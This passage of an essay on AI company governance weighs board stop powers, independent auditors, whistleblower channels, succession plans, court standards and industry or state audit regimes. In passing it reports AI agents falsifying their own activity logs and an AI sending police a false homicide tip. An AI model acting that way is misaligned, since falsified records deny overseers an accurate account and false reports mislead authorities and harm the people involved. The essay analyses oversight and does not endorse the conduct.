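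Directors at OpenAI or Anthropic could defend a stop authority against a chief executive who wanted to abolish it, but directors at Meta or SpaceX could do so only until Zuckerberg or Musk replaced them.

### Directors who can find things out

Directors can't use their power to order a stop if they don't know that anything is wrong. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives had also called for faster testing. Staff concerns don't help a board that hears only from the executives.

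A board could hire its own technical staff to read test results, question researchers and brief directors without managers present. The board wouldn't need new legal powers, because Delaware already lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their job. Ten skilled people at $2 million each would cost $20 million a year, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX for twelve hours of computing. In 2023, such a team could have checked Sutskever's allegations against the records before the board voted.

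Managers might treat the team as spies and answer its requests slowly. Its members might hope for better-paid jobs with the people they were checking. The board could bar them from joining the company for a year or two, although that would make recruiting harder.

Internal auditors would have a narrower job, which is to check whether management's reports match the records. They work for the company, but the board should appoint their head, set the head's pay and be the only body that can dismiss them. Suppose that management leaves 5% of safety incidents out of its reports to the board. If auditors pick n incidents at random from the full records, the chance that they find at least one of the missing ones is

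1 − 0.95^n

With 60 incidents, that is about 95%. So a small team can catch a habit of misreporting, but it would probably miss a single lie about a crucial test, which is what directors have most reason to fear. The method also fails if the records are incomplete. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents falsified their own activity logs in the incidents at OpenAI this summer. A separate system therefore has to keep the records that auditors use.

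Staff may know about a critical test that the board hasn't heard about. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports with directors at least every quarter. A board could go further by opening the channel to all staff and sending urgent reports to an independent director the same day. Toyota lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line, and forbids punishing workers who do.

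Anonymity is weak protection in a team of eight, where everyone can guess who complained. Employees with valuable shares also have a reason to keep quiet, which is another case of the superstakeholder problem. If complaining is easy, some people will do it out of spite, so the board needs its own auditors or staff to find out which complaints are true.

### Writing down what an investigation found

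The inquiry into Altman's dismissal ended with oral briefings, which left directors and outsiders arguing about what the lawyers had found. A board can avoid this by adopting a rule while it is still on good terms with the chief executive. The rule could require any investigation of the chief executive to produce a written report for every director, including those who join later, and a published summary of the main evidence. It should also require investigators to say whether the chief executive misled the board, so that nobody can limit them to a narrower question.

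Written findings would also matter to shareholders, who can ask to inspect a Delaware company's records before suing if they suspect wrongdoing. Since 2025, the law has mostly limited them to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations, so an oral briefing leaves them very little to find.

Lawyers will object that written reports create evidence for the company's opponents. The objection is fair, although lawyers can keep much of a report confidential. Witnesses may also say less if they expect strangers to read their words. A board that puts its findings in writing will sometimes be worse off in court. It should probably accept that disadvantage, because a chief executive who knows that the findings won't be written down has less to fear from an investigation.

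### A limit on founder control

A time limit on a founder's extra votes would give the other shareholders more power over the board. But a company normally has to amend its charter to add one, and shareholders have to approve the amendment, so a founder who controls the vote can block it. Investors have the best chance of getting a limit before a company lists, when they can refuse to buy. That chance has passed at SpaceX and Anthropic, so a stock exchange or a legislature would now have to impose the limit.

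A limit on founder control may not make these companies safer. Hart and Zingales recommend extra votes as a defence against amoral drift, and by their reasoning Meta might care even less about outsiders if Zuckerberg lost his majority to investors. At Anthropic, the trust could still elect most of the board if the founders lost their share, but investors would have a better chance of removing the trust. A limit is therefore more attractive when a mission guardian remains and investors can't easily remove it, even though guardians may overreach.

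A company could tie the limit to its technology instead of a fixed date. For instance, the founder's extra votes might lapse once the company's models could do most of its research without human help. Control would then shift at about the time it mattered most. But the founder would have a strong reason to deny that the models had got that far, and the founder's own staff would be running the tests. A fixed date is less precise but much harder to manipulate.

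### A successor who has already agreed

OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in one weekend. A succession plan would name someone who had agreed to take over at an hour's notice, and would specify who controls access to the models and who calls the main suppliers. The board can adopt one by itself. Sutskever feared that any preparation would alert Altman, but every company needs a plan in case its chief executive dies or falls ill, so a board that updates its plan each year would not reveal that it was considering a dismissal.

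A succession plan depends on the person it names, as OpenAI's board learned from Murati. Directors could better judge a candidate's loyalties if they regularly met senior managers without the chief executive, and if the chief executive didn't choose the candidate. They still couldn't stop a partner from offering jobs to the whole staff, as Microsoft did. Asking partners to promise not to hire the company's staff could break competition law, which restricts agreements between companies not to hire each other's workers.

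With a succession plan, the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic can more credibly threaten to dismiss their chief executives. SpaceX's directors could use their plan only if Musk died, fell ill or chose to leave.

### How a court would apply Gadinis's standard

Boards may not adopt any of these measures while they have so little to fear from the courts. Stavros Gadinis proposed in Fortune a "social business judgment standard", under which judges would examine how directors handle safety.

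Suppose criminals use a company's model to shut down a power grid, and shareholders sue the directors. Under Gadinis's standard, the judge would first ask whether named people had adopted a safety policy for stated reasons, after taking expert advice. The company would then have to show which senior officer was responsible for applying the policy when the model became more capable. Finally, the judge would ask whether the company had audited its own compliance and whether the results had gone to independent directors who knew enough to act on them.

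A board would probably win if it had read a serious warning and given a reasoned answer, even one that turned out to be wrong, but would probably lose if it had waived its own policy, without recording any reasons, because a rival was about to launch.

Delaware's courts already do something similar in extreme cases. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. But these cases mostly concern whether directors tried to make sure the company obeyed the law, and few laws yet specify how safe an AI model must be. Gadinis would have courts also look at how the company sets its own rules.

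Judges could develop the standard case by case, or a legislature could write it into law, but either way somebody has to bring a case. Under present law, the people left without electricity couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission, and almost no SpaceX shareholder owns enough to sue Musk's board. Outsiders have had to turn to other laws. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law.

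The court would also rule after the damage was done. The standard would help most before then, when a company's lawyers advised its directors to name the people responsible, get an audit and write down their reasons.

### The White House commitment

Companies have now promised a few of these measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company will set up internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball adds that the staff who oversee the controls should have enough power to do their jobs. The companies have not agreed to any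 penalties.

In December the six companies accepted a set of deadlines. Each should form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committees could hold their first meetings before any audit is complete.

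The commitment is still an advance for SpaceX, which has said it will use exemptions from some stock-exchange rules on independent committees. But Musk can remove most of the directors who might sit on the new committee. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging a supervisor's independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and that Andersen approved its accounts.

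The administration is sometimes firmer. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). But a warning after an embarrassing incident is less useful to directors than a rule they can read in advance, because they can't build a reporting system around demands they can't predict.

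### An industry body and the Illinois audits

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could set common rules. Demis Hassabis proposed in July that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

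Such a body could make the stronger board powers a condition of membership, for example by requiring every member to have a tested stop or auditors whom the chief executive can't dismiss. That would ease the fear of falling behind, since all members would face the same constraints. The New York clearing house, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, is a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined its member banks when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Legislation later replaced this system.

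But the banks needed the clearing house, and American stockbrokers generally have to join the body that the AI companies are using as a model for theirs. No law requires an AI company to join. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), so the body may start without the companies whose boards are weakest. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but companies that write the rules for their own industry tend to write rules that suit them.

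Illinois will go further than either plan in one respect, because its SB 315 will require the largest developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says this is the first such requirement in any American state. Zuckerberg and Musk will have to accept these audits however many votes they hold. But an auditor's report can't halt a release or dismiss anyone, so a board will still have to act on it. The first audits are also more than a year away, and the leading companies will probably have replaced their best models several times by then.
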